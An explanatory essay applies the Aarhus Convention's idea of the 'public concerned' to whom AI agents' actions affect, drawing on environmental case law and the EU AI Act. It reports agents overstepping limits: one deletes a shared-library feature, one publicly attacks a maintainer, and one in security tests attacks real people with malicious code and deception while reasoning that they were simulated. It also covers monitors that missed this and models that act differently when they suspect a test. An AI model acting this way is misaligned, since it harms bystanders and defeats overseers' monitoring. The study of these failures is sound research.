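The Committee applied the definitions to foreigners in one of its first cases. In 2004 Ukraine began building a shipping canal through the Danube Delta, mostly along the Romanian border. An environmental organisation and Romania both complained to the Committee. In its 2005 findings, the Committee classed the organisation as a member of the public concerned. It added that foreign and international environmental organisations would "generally" qualify too if they had similarly expressed interest in or concern about the procedure.

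That remark about foreign organisations was not needed to classify the one that had complained, so on its own it would be fairly weak authority, but later findings have made it much stronger. In the Hinkley Point case, the Committee read the two definitions together with Article 3(9) and confirmed that both apply across borders. When Spain extended the life of two reactors at Almaraz, 100 kilometres from Portugal, the Committee found that the Portuguese public was "undoubtedly" among those concerned. Grant, a barrister, called the outcome unsurprising in a note on the case. The canal dispute itself went on until December 2023, when Ukraine's environment minister announced a settlement with Romania (Kyiv Independent, 2023).

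Equal treatment does not have to be identical treatment. In a case about the Czech nuclear plant at Temelín, the Committee asked whether people in Germany had received less favourable treatment than people in the Czech Republic. It has also recognised that a rule can discriminate in practice even if its wording treats everyone alike. But in a case about Romania, it declined to require authorities to translate documents into any language that someone requests.

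### Four hard cases

Suppose Ingrid lives 150 kilometres from a planned nuclear plant that will run for 40 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident each year. The chance of a severe accident over the plant's lifetime is about 1 in 2,500. If the wind would carry the fallout to Ingrid's town one time in ten, her own risk over that period is about 1 in 25,000. In ordinary English, she is not "likely to be affected".

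Ingrid probably still belongs to the public concerned. In both the Temelín and the Hinkley Point cases, the Committee found that people may be concerned by a decision on an "ultrahazardous" activity even if the risk of an accident is very small. The Committee considers how bad an accident would be, whether it could harm people and their surroundings within its possible range, and what the people living within that range perceive and fear. It refused to let authorities decide who is concerned from statistics alone. It did not say whether someone like Ingrid is "likely to be affected" or has "an interest", but "an interest" fits her situation better, because a person can have an interest in even a small chance of losing her home.

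The reasoning does not carry over easily to ordinary projects. If Ingrid lived 150 kilometres from a tannery, even its worst accident would not reach her, however much she feared it.

Jonas, for example, drives to an estuary a few times a year to watch birds. He owns nothing there and has no right to find any birds. If a refinery would destroy the nests, his interest almost exactly matches the Committee's example of a factual interest. A tourist who visited once and liked the view is harder to classify, because the bird watchers and anglers in that example want to keep doing something the project could spoil, and the tourist may not plan to return.

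It is harder to say whether a competitor is concerned. Suppose the owner of an existing refinery objects to a new one because it will take her customers. Schneider and Andrusevych list no finding about a competitor under Article 2(5), so we have to reason from other cases. In the Czech case, the Committee tied a person's interest to property, social rights and "other rights or interests relating to the environment" that the project may impair. Lost sales do not relate to the environment, which suggests they are not enough. But the owner would have a good claim if both refineries drew cooling water from the same river and the new one left too little for hers, because the harm would reach her business through the environment.

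Some arguments favour the competitor. Article 2(5) does not limit the kinds of interest that count, and the Committee's list may not have been meant to be complete. The Committee also accepts that the public may comment on every aspect of a project, but a right to raise economic points is different from a right to early notice because of an economic interest. The competitor loses little without early notice, since her company is part of the public and may comment on the application anyway.

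Finally, Karl lives far from the coast, has never visited the estuary and faces no risk from the refinery. He objects because he thinks nobody should build refineries any more. He is entitled to comment, but it is less clear whether he belongs to the public concerned. The Committee wrote in the Hinkley Point case that the public concerned "may also include" people who express an interest without giving any specific reason, as it does in many countries. UNECE's guide similarly refers to an "unspecified interest". But "may" does not require states to include him.

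The guide says the Convention is unclear on whether taking part in a consultation is enough to make someone concerned. It suggests that this is arguably enough, because people who use their right to comment should be able to enforce that right. Karl would be safer joining an environmental organisation that meets the national requirements, since the organisation would not have to prove any interest.

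The last two cases are hard to reconcile, because if people who give no reason may qualify, the competitor is better off keeping quiet about her customers than being honest about them.

### Whether "having an interest" has a limit

Critics can fairly ask how the public concerned still differs from the public if a person can join it by writing a letter. The drafters used two terms and gave the two groups different rights, so they presumably meant them to cover different people. Goodin ran into a similar problem when almost everyone turned out to have an interest in almost everything.

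Article 6 somewhat limits who counts as interested, because the authority is deciding on a particular application, for an activity that the Convention lists or that may significantly affect the environment. If a company applies to build a refinery on an estuary, the authority can ask whom the refinery might harm and who cares about the estuary, without having to ask who might have gained if the company had built a hospital instead.

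Including too many people also does less damage in a consultation than in a vote. If officials read for content, a million letters from indifferent people do not cancel out one neighbour's evidence about her well. But that many letters can make her evidence hard to find, and a small authority may not have the time or money to read them all.

These replies make the breadth of the definition tolerable, but the Committee has not said how weak an interest can be before it stops counting. An authority therefore cannot know in advance whether it has to treat someone like Karl as concerned, and neither can he. National law will probably decide these borderline cases, and countries may reasonably decide them differently.

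The broad definition also helps some people more than others. Karl can express an interest because he knows about the refinery from the news. A tenant beside the site has far more to lose, but if she has never heard of the application, she can't express an interest in it. She has to rely on being "likely to be affected" and on the authority finding out who lives there.

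## Which non-users an AI system's action concerns

A tenant beside a planned refinery relies on an authority to work out whether it may harm her. Usually no authority is involved when an AI agent acts, so the agent or its overseers have to work out whom the action may harm. The Aarhus Convention's definition of the public concerned offers a way to sort the people around an action, even though the Convention does not govern AI agents. Applied to an agent's action, the definition covers people the action affects, people it is likely to affect, and people who have an interest in it.

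### A change to a shared library

A software library is code that many programs reuse. Suppose Oskar, a volunteer, maintains a free library that reads dates, and 2,000 other projects use it. Priya, who works for a parcel company, has permission to publish new versions because she has helped Oskar before. She asks a coding agent to make her company's tracking page load faster. The agent finds that the library spends most of its time working out what two-digit years mean, deletes the code that does this, and publishes a new version. The tracking page now loads faster, and it still works because it always uses four-digit years.

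One of the 2,000 projects is a clinic's appointment system, which stores dates of birth with two-digit years. After the clinic installs the new version, the system can't read some patients' ages, and a woman born in 1958 stops getting reminders about cancer screening.

Priya and her company are principals. Everyone else is a non-user:

| Who | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oskar, the maintainer | Affected | The agent has changed a project he is responsible for, and he will have to deal with the complaints |
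| Developers whose programs use the library | Likely to be affected | Some of their programs read two-digit years and will break |
| Those developers' customers | Likely to be affected if a failure could do them serious harm, otherwise mostly none | The change reaches them only through someone else's program |
| A competing date library | None | It may lose users to a faster rival, but the change does nothing to its code |
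| A group that checks free software for security flaws | Interested | It loses nothing, but changes like this one are what it exists to examine |

Oskar is the most clearly affected because, even if he likes the change, people will write to him when their programs fail. He may also have a complaint about how it was made, since he gave Priya permission to publish improvements, not to remove a feature for her employer's benefit.

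The developers are harder to classify. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 projects read two-digit years. If the agent doesn't know which ones, each developer has a 1 in 20 chance of being harmed, which most people would not call "likely". But the code that the agent is changing runs inside all their programs, which puts them in much the same position as the residents along the Kazakh power line, whom the Compliance Committee counted as concerned. The agent can also search for two-digit years in the projects' code, much of which is public. It would then find that most of the 100 are almost certain to be harmed and rule out most of the others, leaving only the projects with private code uncertain.

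The woman at the clinic loses the most, but the agent has no way to find her. It could still notice that medical software uses the library and that wrong dates in medical records can be dangerous. A missed cancer screening seems serious enough to justify extending the Committee's reasoning about nuclear accidents to patients as a group, even if each patient's risk is very small. Visitors to a recipe website, who might see the wrong date on a comment, are affected only trivially.

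The competing library is in the same position as the refinery owner who fears for her sales. That would change if the library had copied Oskar's code, because the fault would then affect it through the software itself.

The security group resembles an environmental organisation, but no treaty deems it to have an interest, so it would have to show one by pointing to its work. That would be easy if it has checked this library for years. Its claim would be even stronger if the agent had changed code that handles passwords.

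The answers also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. If it could only propose changes for Oskar to accept or refuse, the developers and their customers would probably not be harmed yet. Oskar would still be affected, because he would have to spend time reading the proposal, and proposals sometimes harm maintainers in other ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such a case on its Alignment Science Blog. A maintainer of matplotlib, another shared library, rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed.

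### How assistants built for one user reach other people

Published code is only one way for an AI system to reach strangers. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on how assistants designed for one person come to involve others. Chen, Lu and colleagues searched five databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 3,470 titles and abstracts, then read 237 papers in full.

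The review included a paper only if it dealt with an assistant organised around a single user, showed that at least one other person had become involved, and gave evidence or an argument linking this to a particular risk. Forty-eight papers met these criteria, and searches of Google Scholar and of citations added ten more, for a total of 58.

Chen and colleagues extracted 118 "risk instances" from these studies, separate cases in which an assistant's involvement with another person led to an identifiable risk. The studies' own evidence supported 94 of them, and the other 24 rested on argument. They then grouped the ways other people became involved into five pathways.

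| Pathway | How another person becomes involved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared use | Several people use the same assistant or account | Members of a household want different temperatures from one smart-home assistant |
| Interaction across users | One person's assistant contacts, represents or acts towards someone else | An assistant negotiates with another person for its user |
| Shared infrastructure | Separate users depend on the same memory, database or other hidden component | Two people run a program separately, but it stores their data in one place without telling them apart |
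| Information | A user's files or messages contain details about someone else | An agent combines emails and calendars and infers something sensitive about the user's friend |
| Sensing | A microphone or camera picks up people nearby | An AI note-taker records everyone in a meeting |

Oskar fits this scheme more easily than the woman at the clinic does. In their review, Chen and colleagues count people who receive an assistant's messages or deal with it as directly involved, even if they never chose to use it, and Oskar is roughly in that position. The woman has no contact with the agent, which holds no information about her, and she isn't near its microphone. Chen and colleagues also recognise people who are merely exposed to an assistant's outputs or actions, but place this group in the sensing pathway with people whom a device overhears, where it doesn't fit very well.

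The research also covers people at a distance much less than people who are directly involved. In 100 of the 123 instances where Chen and colleagues recorded the role of other people, the involvement was direct. Environmental law has more experience with people who are affected indirectly, such as those downwind of an incinerator, who seldom have any dealings with it.

The review also sorts the risks into five domains:

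- **Mistakes about who is speaking.** An assistant may treat a bystander's remark as part of the user's request and change what it is doing.
- **Information crossing from one person to another.** A shared voice assistant may reveal something that one user told it in confidence when another user asks a question.
- **Failures of coordination.** Scheduling agents have committed to plans before finding out whether everyone affected was available.
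- **Failures of authority and control.** An agent may follow someone who has no right to instruct it, or carry an invalid approval through to a booking.
- **Social disruption.** People who share an account have deleted their histories or left out sensitive details because the others could read them.

The agent cancelled Ben's seat without checking his plans, which was a failure of coordination, and without asking whether Anna could give up his place, which was a failure of authority.

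Researchers had built or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 risk instances. They had proposed one for another 70, and Chen and colleagues found none for the remaining 16. The tested measures for bystanders mostly limited what an assistant captured, for example by cropping images or filtering out voices. Ways for bystanders to consent in real time or opt out of processing remained proposals.

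The gaps are at least as large once an agent starts to act. None of the 58 studies demonstrated a way to carry several people's preferences through to a final plan that was both workable and fair, and none showed that permission controls reliably stop an invalid approval from leading to a consequential action. Some assistants check permission at one stage of a task but fail to track it at the next.

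Chen and colleagues warn that their counts show what researchers have written about, not how often problems occur in use. Thirty of the 58 studies were preprints, and eight of the risk instances came from a single study. The review also didn't systematically cover legal cases or company reports, which provide some of the best evidence about how agents treat strangers.

### Whether a model recognises a real person

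In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI agents could solve security exercises on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the 122 runs and took unsanctioned actions in nine of those, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

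In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer spotted and rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Much like Oskar, the maintainer had no connection to the task but had a project that happened to look useful for completing it.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its limits. But agents also broke those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people. AISI explains that it was not previously clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI (2026) uses *alignment* to mean whether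 a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good reason to think so, its mistake would be easier to excuse.

 Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether it did.

An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They let the model carry on in a simulation for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

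With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Telling the model that the maintainer was real therefore changed its answers but not its conduct, while an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. This somewhat supports giving agents plain rules, such as never cancelling another person's seat, instead of relying on them to draw the right conclusion from facts about Ben. The researchers added the prohibition to the 16 clarifications, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work alone.

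Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, and listed 15 kinds of argument that did not support that conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that an AI maintained the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a real stranger because no responsible exercise would target one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was in doubt.

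All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because that conclusion always let the task continue. They don't think a lack of ability explains it, since Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

An earlier assessment supports this. In September 2026, Anthropic examined four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. In one of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic had said in July that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now regrets making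 such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

The same caution applies to the AISI investigation, which also relies heavily on models' written reasoning and answers to questions. The evidence about conduct is firmer, but it comes from simulations of security exercises, and Priya's agent does much more ordinary work.

### Newer models and the dispute over test awareness

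To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, several times each. They recorded how often a model attempted a full attack on someone outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave in the runs where they held back.

| Model | Runs | Attempted a full attack on an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
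| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

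GPT-5.5 never attempted a full attack, mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same priorities might get past them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so newer models are not always safer.

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5. The technology site XenoSpectrum reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

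There is some evidence for each explanation, and both could be partly right. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of that training. On the other side, the possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that it came up far more often with the newer Anthropic models. But a model that avoids harming strangers only when it suspects a test would not protect Oskar, so the low percentages are weak evidence about how these models treat people in ordinary work.

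GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved differently towards a maintainer it took to be real.

Rates also vary a lot with the test. In Anthropic's re-creation of an incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. When AISI's researchers placed models in the middle of the original attack, six of the seven they compared often continued it, even though these models said when asked that it would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never continued it. Opus 5 was one of the six, yet it attempted a full attack in only 1% of the fresh exercises. This may be because a model is more likely to continue an attack that its own notes describe as under way than to start one.

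### Recognising someone is not the same as acting on it

An agent can harm a stranger because it doesn't realise that its action affects anyone, or it can realise this and carry on anyway. The evidence shows both failures, and they need different remedies.

If Priya's agent doesn't know that a clinic uses the date library, better information may be enough. Its developer could give it a list of the programs that depend on the library, or have it search for them before it deletes anything. But if the agent would publish the new version even after finding the clinic, more information won't help. Someone has to limit what the agent may do, or make it wait for a person to check.

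A developer who tests only whether a model can name the people affected, without also checking what it does next, will miss the second failure. With enough clarifications, Mythos 5 would have done well on such a test, because it wrote that the attack would harm a real person.

Some failures fall between the two. In one of the incidents Anthropic examined in September, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and was reachable from the exercise network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

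In other cases the model's written reasoning never mentions harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. A model that doesn't write about harm may still have registered it in some way, but there is no sign that it weighed the harm.

Environmental law also distinguishes between leaving people out and ignoring what they say. Czech law left tenants out of building decisions, and a better definition of "the public concerned" would have included them. But a definition can't help tenants whose comments an authority collects and never reads. The duty to take "due account" of the outcome of public participation is meant to protect them.

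Motivated reasoning complicates the distinction, because an agent set on finishing a task may fail to identify people it could easily have identified. Officials who badly want a refinery may likewise persuade themselves that hardly anyone lives downwind. The Convention guards against this by defining the public concerned in advance and letting people outside the authority dispute how it applies the definition. An AI developer could do something similar by fixing the test for who is affected before the task starts and having a separate system apply it. The more accurate judgements from separate copies of Mythos 5 suggest that this could help.

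However, the separate system would need access to the facts that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated.

It also seems sensible for agents to treat people as real unless an overseer has said otherwise in advance. An agent that mistakes a real maintainer for a simulated one harms someone, which is worse than failing an exercise by mistaking a simulated maintainer for a real one. Models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure for internal use of its models, in which 0.76% of the traffic showed signs that the model thought it was in a simulation.

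### Where the comparison with a permit is weak

A public authority may spend a year deciding on one refinery, while a popular agent service might take five million actions in a day. If a person spent one minute considering whom each of those actions might affect, the service would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

Large numbers of actions also change what "likely to be affected" means. Suppose one action in 100,000 seriously harms a stranger. Any single action is very unlikely to cause harm, but if the agent takes five million actions a day, the company that runs the service can expect about 50 people to be seriously harmed daily. The company can't reasonably say it didn't foresee that people would be harmed, even though it couldn't have named any of them.

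Foreseeability should therefore mean something different for the company than for the agent. Before release, the company can ask what kinds of people each type of action tends to harm. Deleting a feature from a shared library, for instance, tends to harm people whose programs use that feature. The agent can then look for particular people who are identifiable from the task, such as Ben, whose name is on the booking.

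Chen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act already requires an assessment for certain high-risk uses that considers the categories of people likely to be affected. They argue that broad categories are not enough, because each step of a task can involve different people's information, instructions or property.

Permits also come from public bodies, which are supposed to act for everyone, whereas Priya's agent works for a parcel company. The agent can't make Oskar answer its questions, but an authority can refuse to consider an application until the applicant describes the effects. Private individuals also have more freedom than public bodies to pursue their own ends, and nobody expects them to hold an inquiry before every decision.

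They still have to think about strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1932, a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Like Ben, she was not the customer. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The court held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty of care. Lord Atkin explained that people must consider anyone their acts will affect so closely and directly that they ought to have that person in mind.

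For a private agent, foreseeability could start from what a careful person doing the same job would notice. A careful programmer would ask whether anyone still used two-digit years before she deleted the code for them, but she would not look up the clinic's patients. She might also skip searching 2,000 projects because it would take her weeks. An agent may be able to do that search in minutes, and it seems fair to expect more foresight when checking takes so little time.

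An agent that tried to find everyone it might affect would have to collect information about people who have nothing to do with its user, so privacy limits how far it should search. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that assistants that track which information belongs to whom may end up storing more identifying data. Priya's agent has good reason to find out whether a clinic uses the library, but none to open the clinic's records.

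The last difference is that a refinery stays in one place, so officials can draw a map, study the wind and assume that people far away are mostly safe. A software library's users may be in any country, and nobody has a complete list of them because much of the code that relies on it is private.

People's connections to what an AI agent changes can help identify who is affected, as distance does for a refinery. The agent could begin with the people who directly use whatever it is about to change, and then consider what kinds of people depend on them. It would have reason to look further only if the harm could be severe, as it could be for patients. Some affected people would still be impossible to foresee, and a company that has looked properly should not be blamed for failing to warn them.

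Unlike a refinery, an agent can also extend its reach during a task. The maintainer in the AISI incident had no connection with the exercise until Mythos 5 searched for a project to use, so a list of affected people drawn up at the start would not have included the maintainer. An agent therefore has to consider whom it may affect each time it is about to touch something that belongs to someone other than its principal. Priya's agent has to do this when it stops working on the parcel company's page and opens Oskar's library.

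## Finding and informing the people concerned

Suppose Priya's agent has identified the clinic whose appointment system it is about to break. The clinic doesn't know yet, so somebody has to tell it early enough for the warning to be useful.

Article 6(2) of the Aarhus Convention requires the public authority to inform the public concerned early in the procedure and in an "adequate, timely and effective manner". The authority must explain what the applicant wants to do, what kind of decision may follow, who will make it and how people can take part. It may publish a notice or contact people individually, "as appropriate".

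The right to request information under Article 4 helps only people who already know there is something to ask about. Under Article 6(2), the authority has to inform the people concerned without waiting for a request. The article doesn't mention a list of these people, but an authority can hardly choose between letters and a newspaper, or between two newspapers, without a fair idea of who should read them. It therefore has to work out who is concerned before it decides, and often before any of them has contacted it.

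If an authority fails to inform the people concerned, they lose most of their other rights too. In the Kazakh power line case, officials apparently didn't invite the residents along the route to hearings in July 2002, and construction started before the hearings took place. As the Compliance Committee pointed out in findings that Andrusevych and Kern reproduce, people who don't know about a hearing can't prepare for it or speak at it. The authority then can't take account of what they would have said.

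### A misleading notice in Lithuania

Lithuanian authorities planned a landfill near the village of Kazokiškės. It was to hold 6.8 million tons of waste over 20 years, according to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Compliance by the European Community with its obligations under the Convention* (2008), which deals with a related complaint about EU funding. But the authorities invited people to take part in a decision about "development possibilities of waste management in the Vilnius region". A villager could have read that invitation without realising that it concerned a landfill near her home.

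In its 2008 findings against Lithuania, the Committee concluded that such an inaccurate notice was not "adequate". It also found that the authorities had not informed people effectively. They should have given everyone who might be concerned "a reasonable chance to learn" about the project and how to take part.

Applying this test, the Committee said that a popular local daily would be much more effective than a weekly official journal. If all the local papers were weeklies, the authorities should choose one that printed 1,500 copies over one that printed 500.

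Lithuanian law also gave people only ten working days to study the documents and prepare. The government replied that nobody had ever called this period unreasonable, but the Committee found it too short for a major landfill. It took a similar view in a case about an Armenian mine, where people had one week to read a large technical file before the first hearing.

Authorities must give the people concerned a reasonable chance of learning about a project, but they don't have to guarantee that everyone does. The Armenian mine was near a village about 180 kilometres from the capital, where people were unlikely to have regular internet access. The authorities had used local television as well as websites and the national press, and the Committee did not find that these channels were ineffective. The right channels depend on the project. Authorities should announce a planned nuclear power station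 widely in national and local media, but a notice in the local media may be enough for a forest road.

### Late notice in Albania

Even a clear notice in the right newspaper is of little use if the authority has already made the important choice. The Albanian case concerned plans for an industrial and energy park near the coastal city of Vlora. At least one of the decisions the Committee examined required further permits before work could begin, so people might have had a chance to comment later.

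The Committee did not think that was good enough. According to findings that Schneider and Andrusevych collect, an authority that approves a project in a particular place without involving the public cannot make up for this by consulting people at later stages. Albania also had no procedure for identifying the people concerned, and an authority without one may not think about the neighbours until it has chosen the site.

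Under the test from this case, people must hear about a project before the first decision that rules out an option they might have preferred, so someone must be responsible for identifying them by then.

The information given to the public must also show that the remaining options are still open. In a later case, Lithuanian officials titled a project "overhead power line" although the line could still legally have gone underground, and their notice and brochures described only overhead technology. The Committee found a breach because readers would have assumed that the officials had already chosen.

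### The German public and Hinkley Point C

The UK granted planning permission for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in March 2013. That summer Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a German member of parliament, complained that the British government had not given people in Germany a chance to take part in the environmental impact assessment.

The Committee agreed that the public concerned in Germany had not had a reasonable chance to learn about the project, according to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*. It adopted its findings on 19 June 2017, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2017). In a letter to Germany in July 2017, more than four years after planning permission was granted, the UK government (2017) offered to share environmental information about the plant but denied that it had breached the Espoo Convention on cross-border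 assessment.

An authority must therefore look for the people concerned wherever the effects may reach, even if it normally publishes notices only in its own country. This can be difficult, and in the Danube canal case the Committee admitted that Article 6(2) gives no guidance on involving people in another country. It suggested that Ukraine could have written to the organisations that had already expressed an interest, used the national media, and reached Romanian citizens through their own government.

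### A notice on the wrong island

*Flausch and Others* (2019), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a planned resort on Ios, a Greek island with about 2,000 permanent residents. The plans included a hotel, a spa, a desalination plant and artificial beaches. In August 2013 the authorities posted a notice in the regional offices on another island, Syros, and published it in a Syros newspaper. They also kept the project file on Syros, which is 55 nautical miles from Ios. The boats did not run every day, and the journey took several hours.

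Ministers approved the resort a year later and put the decision online. Greek law gave people 60 days to challenge it, or 90 if they lived abroad. Three people who owned property on Ios but lived in Belgium, Italy and France said they had learned of the approval only in December 2015, when they could see that work had begun. They and three associations went to court 59 days later.

The Court was interpreting the EU directive on environmental impact assessments, which has notice rules similar to the Convention's and leaves the detailed arrangements to member states. It held that authorities must use channels they can reasonably consider suitable for reaching the people concerned. A notice on Syros seemed unlikely to meet that test unless many people on Ios read the newspaper. Otherwise the notice could be sufficient only if any better method would have required "disproportionate effort". The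 Court suggested putting up notices in the busiest places on Ios or at the building site.

Posters on Ios might still have missed an owner who was in Belgium at the time. The test is whether a channel suits the people concerned as a group, so a channel can pass even if it misses some of them.

Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-280/18* (2019), authorities cannot rely on a deadline for going to court against people who never had a real opportunity to take part. Authorities therefore have a reason to take care in notifying people.

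### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has two provisions that resemble parts of Article 6(2) of the Convention, but together they require much less.

Article 26(11) of the Act requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to inform people that they are "subject to the use" of the system if it makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Separate rules cover law enforcement.

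Suppose a city council uses an AI system to help decide whose housing benefit to stop. The council must tell Hana, a claimant, that it is using the system on her case, but it does not have to tell her landlord, who may lose the rent, or her children, who may lose their home.

Article 26(11) also sets no deadline and gives Hana no opportunity to comment. By contrast, Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This suggests that the legislators chose not to require early notice in Article 26(11).

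Article 27 requires deployers to consider more people but doesn't require anyone to inform them. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must assess how most kinds of Annex III system may affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must record the categories of people and groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and what the deployer will do if those risks materialise.

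The council's assessment should probably mention children in households that depend on the benefit. The council must then notify the regulator of the results and enter a summary in an EU database that is largely open to the public. Hana could find the summary if she knew where to look, so her position is much like that of the property owners on Ios.

The Act also applies to "affected persons" located in the EU, but it doesn't define them. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a definition covering anyone subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it, but the final Act left it out. In ordinary English, "affected persons" would include the landlord and the children as well as Hana. This doesn't give them a right to notice, because each right in the Act has its own conditions, and Article 26(11) covers only people on whom the deployer uses the system.

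Nobody can rely on Article 26(11) or Article 27 yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The two provisions concern only the Annex III uses, and the amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date for those systems to 2 December 2027.

Anna's booking agent would probably fall outside both provisions even then, because Annex III doesn't cover travel bookings. Article 50(1) may help Ben a little. It requires that people dealing directly with an AI system be told that it is AI, unless this is obvious. If the agent writes to Ben, he should therefore learn that it is AI, but nothing in the Act requires the agent to write to him.

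EU data protection law comes closer, because a company that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month how it uses the data, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The travel company got Ben's name from Anna, so it probably has to notify him. But the notice would not cover the loss of his seat, and it may come too late if he is flying on Tuesday.

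### Who gets to see an impact assessment

The assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act is one of several proposals that borrowed from environmental law. While the Act was still a draft, *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) compared algorithmic impact assessments with environmental ones, mainly in the United States.

Metcalf and colleagues argued that accountability needs a developer who explains what it has done, a regulator who judges the explanation, and a public that can challenge the regulator's judgement. Environmental assessments typically involve all three, because people can go to court over a poor assessment. Metcalf and colleagues expected the regulator's priorities to drift towards the developer's if only those two take part.

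A company may have good reason not to find out whom it harms. A court can hold it liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about or could have foreseen, and those dangers are harder to prove if nobody investigates. The company also writes most of the documents, so it can choose which effects to examine.

Article 27 deals with part of this problem, because the organisations it covers have to investigate. It does less to involve the public. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers must notify the regulator of its results, but the Act doesn't require it to publish them.

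### Asking people while building a system

Developers could also find out whom a system affects by consulting people while they build it. Official guidance often recommends this, and *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) investigates whether companies follow the advice.

They began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including intergovernmental bodies, governments and campaign groups. They left out guidance written by private companies, since they wanted to compare it with what those companies do. The documents associated participation with five benefits:

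- It shifts some power over decisions to the people affected.
- It helps developers understand the setting in which people will use the system.
- It reveals risks earlier.
- It increases understanding and trust.
- It lets the public scrutinise and monitor the system.

Kallina, Bohné and Singh then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most of the survey questions were about one particular system, so that people would describe what they had done instead of what they thought was best practice.

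Companies consulted people mainly to make products more valuable to customers or to comply with rules. Kallina and colleagues concluded that these established practices contribute little to the benefits described in the guidance, and that commercial interests discourage companies from going further. The most common software development methods have long involved close contact with customers and likely users. Ben is neither, so a company could follow those methods carefully without ever considering him.

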